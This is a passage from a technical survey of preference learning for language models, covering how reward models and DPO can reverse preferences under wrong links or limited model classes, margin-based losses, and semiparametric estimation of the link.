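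For polynomials of degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. A bigger model may still fix a particular failure, but no fixed degree is safe for every set of responses. This limitation is more serious for a language model, which can produce an enormous number of responses, than for an election with a dozen candidates.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged). For every width of at least two, the fit fails Pareto optimality for some limit on the size of the parameters and some set of responses. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers. These are existence results about carefully placed responses, so they don't indicate how often trained reward models reverse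 unanimous preferences.

### Choosing a ranking without a loss on scores

If convex surrogates fail, an alternative is to minimise the 0-1 loss directly. Among the rankings that a linear reward can produce, Ge and colleagues consider the one that disagrees with voters on the fewest pairs. This rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency, so the surrogate is responsible for the failure on that axiom. But the rule still fails Pareto optimality. When no linear reward can satisfy every voter, reversing one unanimous pair may minimise total disagreement by allowing the ranking to agree with voters on several others. Even a surrogate that perfectly reproduced the 0-1 rule would therefore fail Pareto optimality.

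The loss can also be applied only to the majority's choice on each pair, ignoring how many voters made it. Ge and colleagues show that this restores majority consistency for monotone losses, but they also prove that every linear rule that uses only majorities fails Pareto optimality. In their example, the features of the response that wins every majority vote lie in the middle of the others, so no linear reward can rank it first. Whichever response is ranked above it, there is a set of voters with the same majorities who all prefer the winner to that response. Distinguishing these cases requires information about which pairs are unanimous.

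Their remedy uses this information to build the ranking from the top down. At each position, a linear program checks which of the remaining responses some linear reward could place there while respecting the positions already filled and every unanimous preference. Of these, the rule picks the response with the highest Copeland score, which is the number of opponents a response beats by majority. Ge and colleagues prove that this rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, satisfies both axioms. In the six-response example, it returns the majority's ranking, with c′ above c.

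Applying the rule requires knowing which response the majority prefers in each pair and which preferences are unanimous. A dataset with one judgement per pair doesn't contain this information. The rule also assumes that at least one linear reward agrees with all the unanimous preferences. This is true if every voter's ranking comes from a linear reward, but real annotators might not rank responses that way.

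Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption and measure how far the model has to depart from linearity to satisfy the axioms. They add an adjustment to each response's linear reward and minimize the sum of the adjustments' absolute values, while requiring the preferred response in every unanimous and majority pair to lead by at least a chosen gap. The weights must lie between −1 and 1, because otherwise scaling them up could make the gaps arbitrarily large. If the majorities form cycles, they leave out some majority pairs but keep all the unanimous ones.

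With m responses, the total adjustment never needs to exceed the gap times m²/4, and Nasipuri and colleagues construct cases that need at least half that much. The adjustment can be far smaller on real data. They tested the method on 500 questions from the Habermas Machine dataset, in which five people rank four AI-written statements on each question. With a gap of 0.00001 and 2,000 statements in all, the bound is 10, but the average total adjustment was 0.002.

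Only the linear part of the reward can score new responses, because the adjustments belong to particular responses. Without them, the linear part may violate the axioms that the adjusted rewards satisfy. A second version of the program therefore also penalises the linear part for pairs that it orders wrongly or by too small a gap. On the same dataset, the resulting linear reward reversed 0.4% of unanimous preferences and 1.7% of other majority preferences, compared with 2.2% and 22.7% for a linear reward fitted with the logistic loss. These rates are for the pairs used in fitting, and 768 features for 2,000 statements leave plenty of room to overfit. Still, they show that much better linear rewards existed for these data than the one fitted with the logistic loss.

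### When the direction of the reward survives a wrong link

A convex loss can also recover the wrong ordering when the true reward is linear and shared by all annotators, but the link is unknown. Suppose the true weights are (3, 1), and annotators compare only pairs that differ by 1 in a single feature. With the careless annotators from the earlier four-response example, a response that leads by 3 wins 90% of the time, and one that leads by 1 wins 80%. The link compresses the larger weight more than the smaller one, so the logistic fit gives weights of 2.20 and 1.39. If one response is 1 higher than another on the first feature and 2 lower on the second, its true reward is 1 higher, but the fit scores it 0.58 lower.

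This distortion disappears, however, if the feature differences are suitably distributed. Econometricians and statisticians found such conditions in the 1980s. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, gave conditions under which maximum likelihood still works in discrete choice models despite a misspecified distribution. Li and Duan then treated regression in general in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*. They allow any link, provided that the outcome depends on the features only through one weighted sum, as in what is called a single-index model.

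Their result requires a convex loss whose expected value has a minimum, and a condition on the features. For comparisons, let x be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, let θ* be the true weights, and let t = θ*·x be the true reward difference. The condition is that, for any other weights θ, the average of θ·x among pairs with the same t is proportional to t:

E[θ·x | t] = c·t,

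where c can depend on θ but not on t. This holds for all θ if x has an elliptically symmetric distribution centred on zero, which means that some linear change of the features would make the distribution look the same in every direction. The normal distribution is the standard example.

Park and Weisberg (1995), in *Fisher Consistency of GEE Models Under Link Misspecification*, give a short proof based on Jensen's inequality, which we can adapt to comparisons. Consider all the pairs with a given true reward difference t. They share the same preference probability, Φ(t), and therefore the same conditional risk C(u), where u = θ·x is the fitted score difference. The values of u may vary from pair to pair. Since C is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of C(u) over these pairs is at least C of the average u. By the condition on the features, the average u is c·t. So

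E[C(θ·x) | t] ≥ C(c·t).

The right-hand side is the risk on the same pairs with weights cθ* instead of θ. Averaging over all values of t shows that, for any weights θ, some multiple cθ* of the true weights has an expected loss no higher than that of θ. If φ is strictly convex and the feature differences vary in every direction, cθ* has strictly lower expected loss unless θ is itself a multiple of θ*.

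It remains to check that the multiple is positive, since a negative one would reverse every pair. As we increase k from zero, the expected loss of the weights kθ* initially changes at the rate

φ′(0) · E[(2Φ(t) − 1)t].

If the link is increasing and Φ(0) = 1/2, then 2Φ(t) − 1 has the same sign as t, so the expectation is positive. A calibrated convex loss has φ′(0) < 0, so the loss falls as k rises from zero, and the best k is positive. For a limited model, calibration guarantees the correct order if the condition on the features also holds, but not on its own.

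The proof also shows why the wrong link does no harm here. Any part of θ that points away from θ* makes the fitted scores vary among pairs for which annotators' preferences are identical. A convex loss penalises this variation as noise, whatever the link is. The condition fails when annotators compare only pairs that differ in one feature, as in the example with weights (3, 1). The fitted score then varies systematically with t, and the model can lower its loss by changing the direction of θ to fit the shape of the link.

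This result is stronger than recovering a ranking of the compared responses, because the fitted reward equals the true reward up to a positive scale. It therefore orders all responses correctly, including new ones, as long as their true rewards follow the same weights. The scale remains unknown because it depends on the link.

The squared loss is the squared distance between the score difference u and the label, which is +1 or −1, so training is ordinary linear regression and has a closed-form solution. *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (2016) traces this estimator to Brillinger's work in 1983. It shows that an increasing link always leaves the signal the regression needs, and that with n observations and d features the error shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the error, without any need to estimate the link.

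### How much the condition on the features demands

A developer can examine the feature differences to see whether they are close enough to elliptical, without knowing the link or collecting any labels. Park and Weisberg think this condition will hold approximately in many problems, but they also simulated a case where it can fail. They generated data with a quadratic link and fitted a model with a straight-line link, 20 times for each setting. With normally distributed features, the average angle between the true and fitted weights was small. With exponentially distributed features, which are skewed, it was 26 degrees when the true weights were (1, −1). When the weights were (1, 1), the error was about as small as with normal features, because the skewed features satisfy the condition in that direction.

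So a violation matters more for some true rewards than for others, and the developer doesn't know the true reward in advance. A follow-up by Duan and Li (1991), *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, bounds the error in the direction that least squares estimates when the condition fails. Preference data could easily violate the condition. If half of the pairs differ mainly in length and the other half mainly in politeness, their feature differences form a cross instead of an ellipse, much like the comparisons that led to the reversal above.

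### Balanced comparisons when voters disagree

Hollender and Kraiczy reach a similar condition in a different way, for linear rewards. They suppose that the feature differences all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. If at least two voters have weights that point in different directions, the fitted reward satisfies Pareto optimality for any loss that is convex, non-increasing, bounded below and differentiable with φ′(0) < 0. This holds for every possible pair of responses, even pairs that differ in a direction missing from a particular dataset.

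Under this design, a voter's share of the loss depends only on the length of θ and the angle between θ and the voter's weights. Suppose all the voters favour a change in some direction, but θ scores it negatively. We can then tilt θ towards that direction, keeping its length the same, so that its angle to every voter's weights shrinks. This lowers every voter's loss, so θ wasn't the minimum.

Equal lengths in equally common directions are a special case of elliptical symmetry. Hollender and Kraiczy's theorem extends to the general elliptical case, because a linear change of features can turn the ellipse into a sphere without altering anyone's preferences. Both theorems therefore need roughly the same kind of data, but they make different assumptions about annotators. Li and Duan assume that everyone shares one reward, and they let noise or an unknown link affect the choices. Hollender and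 Kraiczy assume that voters never make mistakes but each have a different reward. Li and Duan's result recovers the shared reward, while Hollender and Kraiczy's guarantees only that the fit respects unanimous preferences.

Pairwise majority consistency can still fail. Suppose the two groups of voters from the six-response example instead compare pairs whose feature differences follow a standard normal distribution. Minimising the squared loss then gives √(2/π) times the average of the voters' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. For the 60–40 split, this is (−0.20, 0.46). The fit now ranks c′ above c, as all voters do, but it ranks b above a, although 60% of them prefer a.

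Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable here. With two groups, the axiom requires the fit to follow the larger group completely, so if a few voters switching groups changed which one was larger, the reward would switch from one group's weights to the other's. They have in mind groups that stand for principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, where a compromise may be preferable.

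The equal lengths also matter. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example in which the directions are uniform but the lengths trace an ellipse, and the logistic loss fails Pareto optimality. (Elliptical symmetry would also require more comparisons along the long axis than the short one, so this example doesn't have it.) Developers can make the lengths equal by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. Balancing the directions is harder and may require giving some comparisons more weight or collecting new ones.

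### DPO with a limited policy class

In DPO the scores come from the policy, so any limit on the policy also limits the scores. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't adjust each response's probability independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then performs the same weighted projection as before, but that the mismatch now comes from the model class and can occur even when the logistic link is correct.

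Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is best. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The trained policy has one parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Up to a constant, the DPO scores are then t, −t and 0, where t = βθ, so raising the first response's score lowers the second's by the same amount.

No value of t orders all three responses correctly, but a negative t puts the best one first. If annotators compare every pair equally often, DPO finds t = −0.43. If they mostly compare the first response with the third, t rises because the first is better, and this pushes the best response down. Once annotators compare this pair more than about 3.65 times as often as each of the others, t becomes positive and DPO ranks the best response last. At 10 times as often, t = 0.40. With β = 1, training then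 lowers the best response's probability from 33% to 21% and the policy's average reward from 2 to 1.90, even though the data are unlimited and correctly modelled.

If scores were unrestricted, a reversal could never occur with only three responses, even under an unknown link. The example also doesn't depend on rare responses, since the reference policy makes all three equally likely. Gopalan and colleagues use the example to argue that good coverage of the responses is not enough for DPO to find the best policy.

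A separate reward model would avoid the problem in this case. If it learned the three rewards accurately, reinforcement learning on the same one-parameter policy would make the second response more likely, because that raises the average reward. Gopalan and colleagues design a variant, AuxDPO, to imitate this. During training, AuxDPO adds an auxiliary variable to each response's score. It constrains these variables so that, on their own, they would not change the policy that reinforcement learning chooses, at least when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference.

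In the example, the constraint allows the first two scores to shift together. The true rewards (2, 3, 1) are the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can represent, and (2.5, 2.5, 1), which the auxiliary variables can represent. AuxDPO therefore finds t = −0.5 no matter how often annotators compare each pair. Gopalan and colleagues derive the method for the logistic link, but in this small case the auxiliary variables leave all three scores free, so the best response would still gain probability under any increasing link.

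They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. The original model answered 25% of the questions correctly, compared with 27% after training with DPO, 32% with IPO and 39% with AuxDPO. However, IPO did better than AuxDPO on one of the tests with a smaller Llama model. The experiments measure accuracy on questions with known answers, so they can't separate the effect of a limited policy class from that of a wrong link in the preference data.

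## The case for requiring a margin

The reversals described so far in limited reward models came from particular arrangements of responses, comparisons or voters. Mohri and Zhong argue more broadly that, for classes of models such as neural networks, minimising a standard surrogate loss guarantees nothing about the order of responses. They argue that a guarantee requires a loss that enforces a minimum gap, or margin, between the better response's score and the worse one's.

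### Guarantees for a limited class

Calibration covers only unrestricted models, so Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, took the limits of the class H into account. Let R(h) be the share of comparisons that a model h gets wrong and R_φ(h) its expected surrogate loss, and let R*(H) and R*_φ(H) be the lowest values that any model in H reaches. An H-consistency bound has the form

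R(h) − R*(H) + M(H) ≤ Γ(R_φ(h) − R*_φ(H) + M_φ(H)),

where Γ never decreases and Γ(0) = 0.

M and M_φ are minimisability gaps. M_φ(H) is the lowest expected loss that a single model in H can reach over all pairs, minus the expected loss we could reach by picking the best model in H for each pair separately. The gap is zero if one model is best on every pair. In the earlier example with rewards 4, 2 and 0 and a saturating link, the gap for the logistic loss is the 0.0030 of excess risk that no choice of scores could remove.

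With the gaps included, both sides of the bound measure how far h falls short of the best that H can do on each pair. The bound is useful if Γ(t) is small when t is small. For the logistic loss and unrestricted functions, the result of Wills and colleagues gives Γ(t) = √(2t).

### A pair that no model can separate

Mohri and Zhong prove that no useful Γ exists for any continuous, non-increasing loss if H meets three conditions:

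- H is equicontinuous. In their definition, for any ε > 0 there is a prompt with two different responses whose scores differ by less than ε under every model in H.
- H is regular, so for any pair it contains a model that orders it correctly, whichever response is better.
- H contains the zero function, which gives every response a score of zero.

If a bound holds for every model in H and every distribution of comparisons, and Γ is continuous at zero, then Γ(t) is at least 1 for all t. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Pairwise Misranking Loss Surrogates*, had already reached this conclusion for ranking in general.

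The proof supposes that all the data consist of one pair of near-synonymous responses, that annotators always prefer the second, and that no model in H separates the two by more than ε, say 0.01. The lowest possible logistic loss is then 0.688. The zero function has a loss of 0.693, within 0.005 of the best. But it ties the two responses, and the paper counts ties as a preference for the first, so its error rate is 1. Some other model in H gets the pair right, so the best error rate is 0. With only one pair, both minimisability gaps are zero. As ε shrinks, the zero function's excess loss goes to zero while its excess error stays at 1, so Γ(0) must be at least 1.

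Mohri and Zhong describe this as the model being able to "cheat" by making score differences vanishingly small, but that description of training is misleading because shrinking a correct gap always raises the logistic loss. The zero function looks good here only because every other model in the class does almost as badly.

### What the counterexample assumes

The tie convention does not matter, because regularity guarantees a model that puts the pair in the wrong order rather than tying it. This model's gap is also below 0.01, so its loss is within about 0.01 of the best.

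The condition on H matters more. Mohri and Zhong say that language models meet it because they are continuous, but continuity of each model isn't enough, because the same pair has to be a counterexample for every model in the class. If H allows scores to be multiplied by any constant, we can take a model that orders the pair correctly and scale up its scores until the gap is as large as we like. So the theorem needs a limit on how steep the models can be, such as a cap on the size of the weights.

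Mohri and Zhong also prove that DPO is consistent on a finite set of noise-free comparisons if some model orders them all correctly and its logits can grow without bound. This guarantee is weak because, with n equally frequent pairs, the average logistic loss must fall below 0.693/n to ensure that every pair is in the right order. For 20,000 pairs, that threshold is about 0.00003. Real training lies somewhere between this case and the one with capped scores, since nothing strictly caps the scores but training stops after a limited number of steps.

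The most important assumption is that annotators always prefer one response to another, although every model in H scores the two almost identically. This couldn't happen if annotators shared a reward in H and a smooth link. The two rewards would differ by less than 0.01, and under a logistic link preferences would split about 50.2 to 49.8. Ranking the pair wrongly would then lower accuracy by half a percentage point.

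In that setting we can prove a useful bound with no margin at all. Assume that H contains the true reward and every scaled-down copy of it, and that the link's slope never exceeds k, where k is at least 1/4. Take a pair with true reward difference t > 0, and let θ = 2η − 1 be the accuracy at stake. The limit on the slope gives θ ≤ 2kt. A model that orders the pair wrongly has a logistic risk of at least C(0), where C is the conditional risk. C has slope −θ/2 at zero and curvature of at most 1/4, so

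C(u) ≤ C(0) − θu/2 + u²/8.

Some scaled-down copy of the true reward has u = θ/(2k), because this is no larger than t. Substituting it shows that the mistake adds at least θ²/(8k) to the logistic risk, compared with the best that H can do on the pair. Averaging over pairs as before gives

lost accuracy ≤ √(8k · (R_φ(h) − R*_φ(H) + M_φ(H))).

For the logistic link, k = 1/4 and the bound is √(2t), the same as in Wills and colleagues. For the probit link, k is 0.40 and the constant under the root rises from 2 to 3.2. The guarantee is therefore still informative under an unknown link if the link's slope is bounded and the class contains the reward. However, an unknown link can leave a minimisability gap that training never removes, and that gap is large enough to allow the reversals in the earlier examples.

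Mohri and Zhong prove that M_φ(H) is zero for the logistic loss if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and H contains the true reward. Their own analysis is more general, as they say, because it also covers data that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit. But when both conditions hold, the bound above needs no margin.

### Declining close pairs

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Ranking with Abstention*, address the same obstacle by having the learner decline to order any two inputs whose distance is at most γ and incur a fixed loss c each time. This makes the bounds informative. For linear models with weights of norm at most W, trained with the hinge loss, an excess surrogate loss of t allows an excess target loss of at most t/min(Wγ, 1), again apart from minimisability gaps. With W = 1 and γ = 0.1, an excess surrogate loss of 0.01 allows an excess target loss of up to 0.1. The bound grows without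 limit as γ approaches zero.

Abstention doesn't alter training, because the surrogate loss is unchanged. It removes pairs from the target if the theory gives no guarantee for them. This suits a system that can refer close comparisons to a person, but a language model's policy still has to assign a probability to both responses.

Their experiment also gives some idea of how badly ordinary training does on close pairs. They used the exponential loss to train an image network to rank pictures by class number on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The network misordered 8.33% of 10,000 test pairs. At a distance threshold of 0.3, no pairs were close enough to decline. At a threshold of 0.7, the total loss was 8.25% with a penalty of 0.1 for declining a pair, and 11.20% with a penalty of 0.5. These figures imply that the learner declined about 7% of pairs, and that the network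 would have misordered roughly 11% of them, compared with 8% of the rest. The network did worse on close pairs, but was nowhere near the total failure that the theorem allows.

### Moving the margin into the loss

If every model in H separated every pair by at least γ, an excess logistic risk of t would lower accuracy by at most t/γ. But ordinary neural networks can't meet this condition, as Mohri and Zhong explain. If a network scores one response higher for some prompts and the other higher for different prompts, and its scores vary continuously between them, the two scores must be equal somewhere in between.

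They therefore put the margin into the loss, replacing φ(u) with φ(u − γ). For the logistic loss this gives log(1 + e^(γ − u)), so a correctly ordered pair has a substantial loss until its score gap is well above γ. The shifted loss is convex and still calibrated over all functions, but its score differences are no longer log-odds. With γ = 0.7, a pair that splits 60–40 gets a score difference of 0.60 instead of 0.41.

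The guarantee comes from a short argument. If a pair is in the wrong order, u is at most zero, so its shifted loss is at least φ(−γ). The share of wrongly ordered comparisons therefore can't exceed the average shifted loss divided by φ(−γ). Mohri and Zhong rearrange this into an H-consistency bound in which the excess shifted loss has a coefficient of 1/φ(−γ), plus an extra term, the margin approximation gap:

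A_γ(H) = (lowest shifted loss, pair by pair)/φ(−γ) − (lowest error rate, pair by pair).

On the near-synonymous pair from the proof, with γ = 0.7, this extra term equals 0.994, so the repaired bound still allows an error rate of about 1. No choice of margin could have avoided this, because the shifted loss is also continuous and non-increasing, and the negative theorem therefore applies to it. Once we allow an extra term, the same argument works with no margin, because the error rate is at most R_φ(h)/φ(0). Mohri and Zhong note that the two bounds are identical for the exponential loss, since shifting it only multiplies it by a constant. So the theorems don't establish that a margin in the loss is necessary.

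Disagreement among annotators weakens the bound further. If every pair splits 60–40, the best possible predictor has an error rate of 40%, but the logistic bound on that rate is 97% without a margin and 96% with γ = 0.7. Mohri and Zhong prove that the extra term vanishes when scores can grow without limit, but only if some model predicts every comparison correctly. No model can do that when annotators disagree about the same pair.

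### How large a margin a model can meet

If no model in H can separate two responses by more than K, a margin above K is out of reach. Mohri and Zhong measure the cost with the margin-capacity profile, φ(K − γ)/φ(−γ). This is the lowest value the error bound can take when preferences are noise-free. They compare the logistic loss with polynomial hinge losses, max(0, 1 − u)^k, which penalise wrongly ordered pairs more steeply as k increases. For K = 0.5, the profiles are:

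| Loss | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| Hinge (k = 1) | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| Squared hinge (k = 2) | 25% | 56% | 69% |
| Cubic hinge (k = 3) | 13% | 42% | 58% |

The squared and cubic losses give lower bounds than the logistic, as Mohri and Zhong argue, but for each loss the bound gets worse as the margin grows. A margin helps only when the model can accommodate it. If K is 10 and the excess loss is 0.01, their approximate formula gives a best logistic margin of about 3, which lowers the error bound from 1.45% with no margin to 0.35%.

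The advantage of steeper losses also depends on the preferences being noise-free. For a perfect predictor on pairs that split 60–40, the cubic hinge bound is 97%, the same as the logistic bound.

### Scaling the margin by distance

A fixed margin requires the same gap between two paraphrases as between a good answer and a bad one. Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) instead uses a margin of τΔ(y1, y2), where Δ is a distance between the responses and τ sets the scale. Mohri and Zhong suggest using edit distance, the distance between embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning), or the difference between the rewards a teacher model assigns. In their main experiments, τ is about 3.4 and Δ is one minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings. Two responses with a similarity of 0.95 have a margin of about 0.17, and two with a similarity of 0.6 have a margin of about 1.36.

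The supporting theorem covers a version of the loss that divides each pair's term by φ(−τΔ), giving similar pairs more weight. The SA-DPO objective omits these weights. It is also in tension with the original argument, which relied on near-synonyms, because it removes almost all of the margin for those pairs. In effect, this removes the requirement to order them, much as abstention does.

### The experiments

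Mohri and Zhong compared SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, a method that drops the reference policy and uses a fixed margin. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes SimPO and a similar method, ODPO, as the logistic loss of a score difference minus a target margin. Mohri and Zhong tuned SimPO's margin to 0.7 and set τ so that SA-DPO's average margin matched it. They trained Llama-3-8B on 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5-7B on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, five times each. They divided the test pairs into distinct and ambiguous pairs at the median semantic distance. The hardest subset is the most ambiguous 20%.

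| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, ambiguous | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, hardest | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Argilla, distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla, ambiguous | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO was the most accurate throughout, mostly by one or two points over SimPO. It isn't clear how much of this comes from the margin, because SimPO differs from DPO in more than its margin and the comparison doesn't include DPO with a fixed margin added. SA-DPO also gained the most on the hardest pairs, where its margins should be smallest, which is odd if close pairs are the ones that need a margin. DPO ordered 72% to 77% of ordinary test pairs correctly without a margin.

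With the PairRM model as the judge, SA-DPO's written responses won 58.5% of comparisons with DPO's on 200 prompts. With that many prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 65%.

Two controlled tests are harder to interpret. In the first, Mohri and Zhong trained on 100 pairs of nearly identical responses. DPO stalled at a loss of 0.170, while SA-DPO reached 0.003. They attribute SA-DPO's lower loss to its relaxed margin. But DPO has no margin to relax, and for any given policy SA-DPO's loss is at least as high as DPO's. The score gaps they report are about 1.7 for DPO and 6.3 for SA-DPO, so SA-DPO separated the nearly identical responses more than DPO did.

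The second test used Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, a margin of 1 and a small number of trainable parameters. Accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. Human annotators disagree too often for any model to predict 99.7% of new judgements, so these figures probably measure how well each loss fits the training pairs.

Low accuracy in other studies isn't direct evidence for the theorem either. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, track which pairs DPO ranks correctly during training. They count a pair as correct when the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, but a correct DPO score difference doesn't guarantee that.

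### Margins and close pairs in reward models

Tests on separate reward models give little support for a margin. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a 27-billion-parameter model with each of eight losses and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. The plain logistic loss averaged 93.8%, the hinge loss 93.3%, and a squared loss with a margin 92.3%. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) added margins based on known reward differences to the logistic loss for two smaller models. Average accuracy fell by about one point for both.

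One possible reason is that a margin can penalise predictions that are already good. If a model scores the better response 3 points higher and the required margin is also 3, the shifted logistic loss is 0.693, the same as the plain loss for a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) warns that such high losses can push a model away from correct predictions.

Xie and colleagues find that close pairs cause a problem through the size of the training updates. Each pair's update to the weights in a reward model's final scoring layer is proportional to the prediction error times the distance between the two responses' features. If two pairs have the same prediction error but the responses in one are ten times closer together, that pair produces a tenth of the update. This matters for reasoning tasks, where a correct solution and a wrong one may differ by a single step.

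Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by this distance, relative to a running average. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 80.7% for one model and from 71.7% to 76.9% for the other. NormBT gives close pairs more weight, while SA-DPO is less demanding on them. Which approach is better presumably depends on whether close pairs in the data are paraphrases or contain small but decisive errors. *From Individual to Common* (Yin and Shi, 2026) found that language models trained on pairs with only subtle differences did better than those trained on pairs with clear gaps in quality, which suggests that close pairs can be worth learning from.

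### Margins under a wrong link

A margin doesn't correct the reversals that a wrong link causes, and it can make them worse. In the earlier four-response chain, A–X–Y–B, the logistic loss put B above A by 0.58 although A was better. A margin of 1 increases that lead to 1.21, because it widens the fitted gap on every compared pair, and B is two of these gaps above X while A is only one. Correcting the order then takes about one direct comparison of A and B for every 10 of each other pair, instead of one for every 13. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the equal-comparison theorem also covers the logistic loss with a margin, so the order is correct with or without one.

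Margins that match the true reward gaps would fix this example. With a margin of 3 for A against X and 1 for the other two pairs, A scores 5.08 and B scores 4.31, which is the right order even without direct comparisons. Mohri and Zhong suggest using a teacher's reward gaps, which would give these margins if the teacher were accurate. But the teacher would then supply the sizes of the reward differences, which choices alone don't reveal when the link is unknown.

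## The case for estimating the link from the data

If the comparisons are varied enough, a developer can infer the relative sizes of the reward gaps from the choices alone, without knowing the link or getting the gaps from a teacher model. The developer can then estimate the link and the scores together.

Kallus gives the fullest treatment of this approach in a December 2025 paper, since revised. Semiparametric preference optimisation (SPO) assumes that choices depend on reward differences through an increasing link, but does not specify its shape. It is designed to recover the sizes of reward differences up to a common scale, whereas *Sign-SZPO* avoids the link by estimating only the signs of value differences.

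### From the best policy to a single-index model

A developer wants the policy with the highest expected reward among all policies whose average divergence from the reference policy is at most some budget κ. The divergence is the average of f(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from the reference policy, where f is a convex function. Setting f(u) = u log u gives KL, and other choices of f give several other divergences.

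We can find this policy with Lagrange multipliers, provided that always choosing the highest-reward response would exceed the budget. Let β* be the multiplier on the divergence, and λ(x) the one that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y | x) to zero gives

r(x, y) = β* f′(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + λ(x).

For KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, and this is the equation behind DPO. As in DPO, λ(x) cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. What remains is the index t*(y1, y2), the difference between the two f′ terms. For KL, it is the log-ratio of policy to reference probability for y1 minus the same log-ratio for y2, or the DPO score difference before multiplying by β. The preference probability is then

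η(y1, y2) = Φ(β* t*(y1, y2)) = Ψ(t*(y1, y2)), where Ψ(t) = Φ(β* t).

We know neither Φ nor β*, but we don't need to separate them, because Ψ combines them into one unknown increasing function. The result is a single-index model, in which choices depend on the prompt and the two responses only through the number t*, and the link Ψ can be any increasing function. DPO is the special case in which the developer fixes Ψ as a logistic function with a chosen β.

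If the class of policies that the developer can train contains π*, then one policy in the class has the index t*, and training amounts to finding that policy. The index comes from the language model's own probabilities, so this approach doesn't need a separate reward model either.

### Fixing the scale with the divergence budget

Choices can't determine the scale of the index. If we double every index value and let the link rise half as steeply, all the predicted probabilities stay the same. Kallus therefore leaves the scale unspecified during training and uses the budget κ to set it afterwards.

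Suppose training has produced a log-ratio h(x, y) for each response. For KL, the developer considers the policies

π_β(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(h(x, y)/β)

and chooses the β for which the average divergence equals κ. Raising β lowers the divergence, so only one value works. For example, take a reference policy that gives three responses equal probability, and a budget of 0.2. If the learned log-ratios are 0, 1 and 2, then β must be 1.19. If they are 0, 3 and 6, β must be 3.57. Both cases give the same policy, with probabilities of 11.5%, 26.7% and 61.8%.

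This recalibration uses prompts but no preference labels. With m held-out prompts, the error it adds to the policy shrinks roughly as √(log m/m). Kallus also proves that the calibrated policy's distance from the optimal one is at most a constant times the error that remains in the log-ratios after the best rescaling and the best shift for each prompt.

Recalibration is harder for a language model that writes one token at a time, because the calibrated policy is a weighted geometric average of the trained and reference policies over whole responses. Kallus approximates this policy by mixing the two models' next-token scores, with weight 1/β on the trained model and 1 − 1/β on the reference. An exact method would also account for the total weight of all possible continuations after each token. The approximation works best when the trained policy stays close to the reference.

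### Why choices can reveal the sizes of the gaps

Comparisons among three or more responses can reveal the relative sizes of reward gaps even when the link is unknown. Without the link, a 90% win rate might come from a gap slightly larger than the one behind an 80% win rate, or from one ten times larger. Comparing three responses A, B and C helps distinguish these cases because the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C.

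The careless annotators from before compare the four responses with rewards A = 3, B = 2, Y = 1 and X = 0. A beats B, B beats Y, and Y beats X, each 80% of the time. If the link is strictly increasing, equal win rates mean equal gaps, so Y, B and A are one, two and three units above X. Comparing B and A directly with X then gives the win rates for gaps of two and three units, which are 88.6% and 90%. We have now recovered the spacing of all four responses and three points on the link, though not the size of the unit, without assuming anything about the link's shape except that it is strictly increasing.

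Kallus turns this idea into a general proof, which goes as follows.

1. Suppose that a second policy, with index t, explains every choice as well as the optimal policy does. Because the link is free, this happens whenever t* = m(t) for some function m that never decreases.
2. For three responses to one prompt, the index of y1 against y3 is the sum of the index of y1 against y2 and that of y2 against y3. This is true of both t and t*. If t takes the values u and v on the two shorter steps, then m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).
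3. This is Cauchy's functional equation. If the data contain enough triples for it to hold for every u in the range of the index and every sufficiently small v, it holds for larger v too, because we can divide a large step into small ones.
4. The equation makes m proportional to its argument at all rational multiples of a given step. Since m never decreases, it can't jump away from that line in between, so m(u) = au for some a ≥ 0.
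5. Therefore t* = at, and the two policies become identical after recalibration, apart from the trivial case in which t* is zero everywhere.

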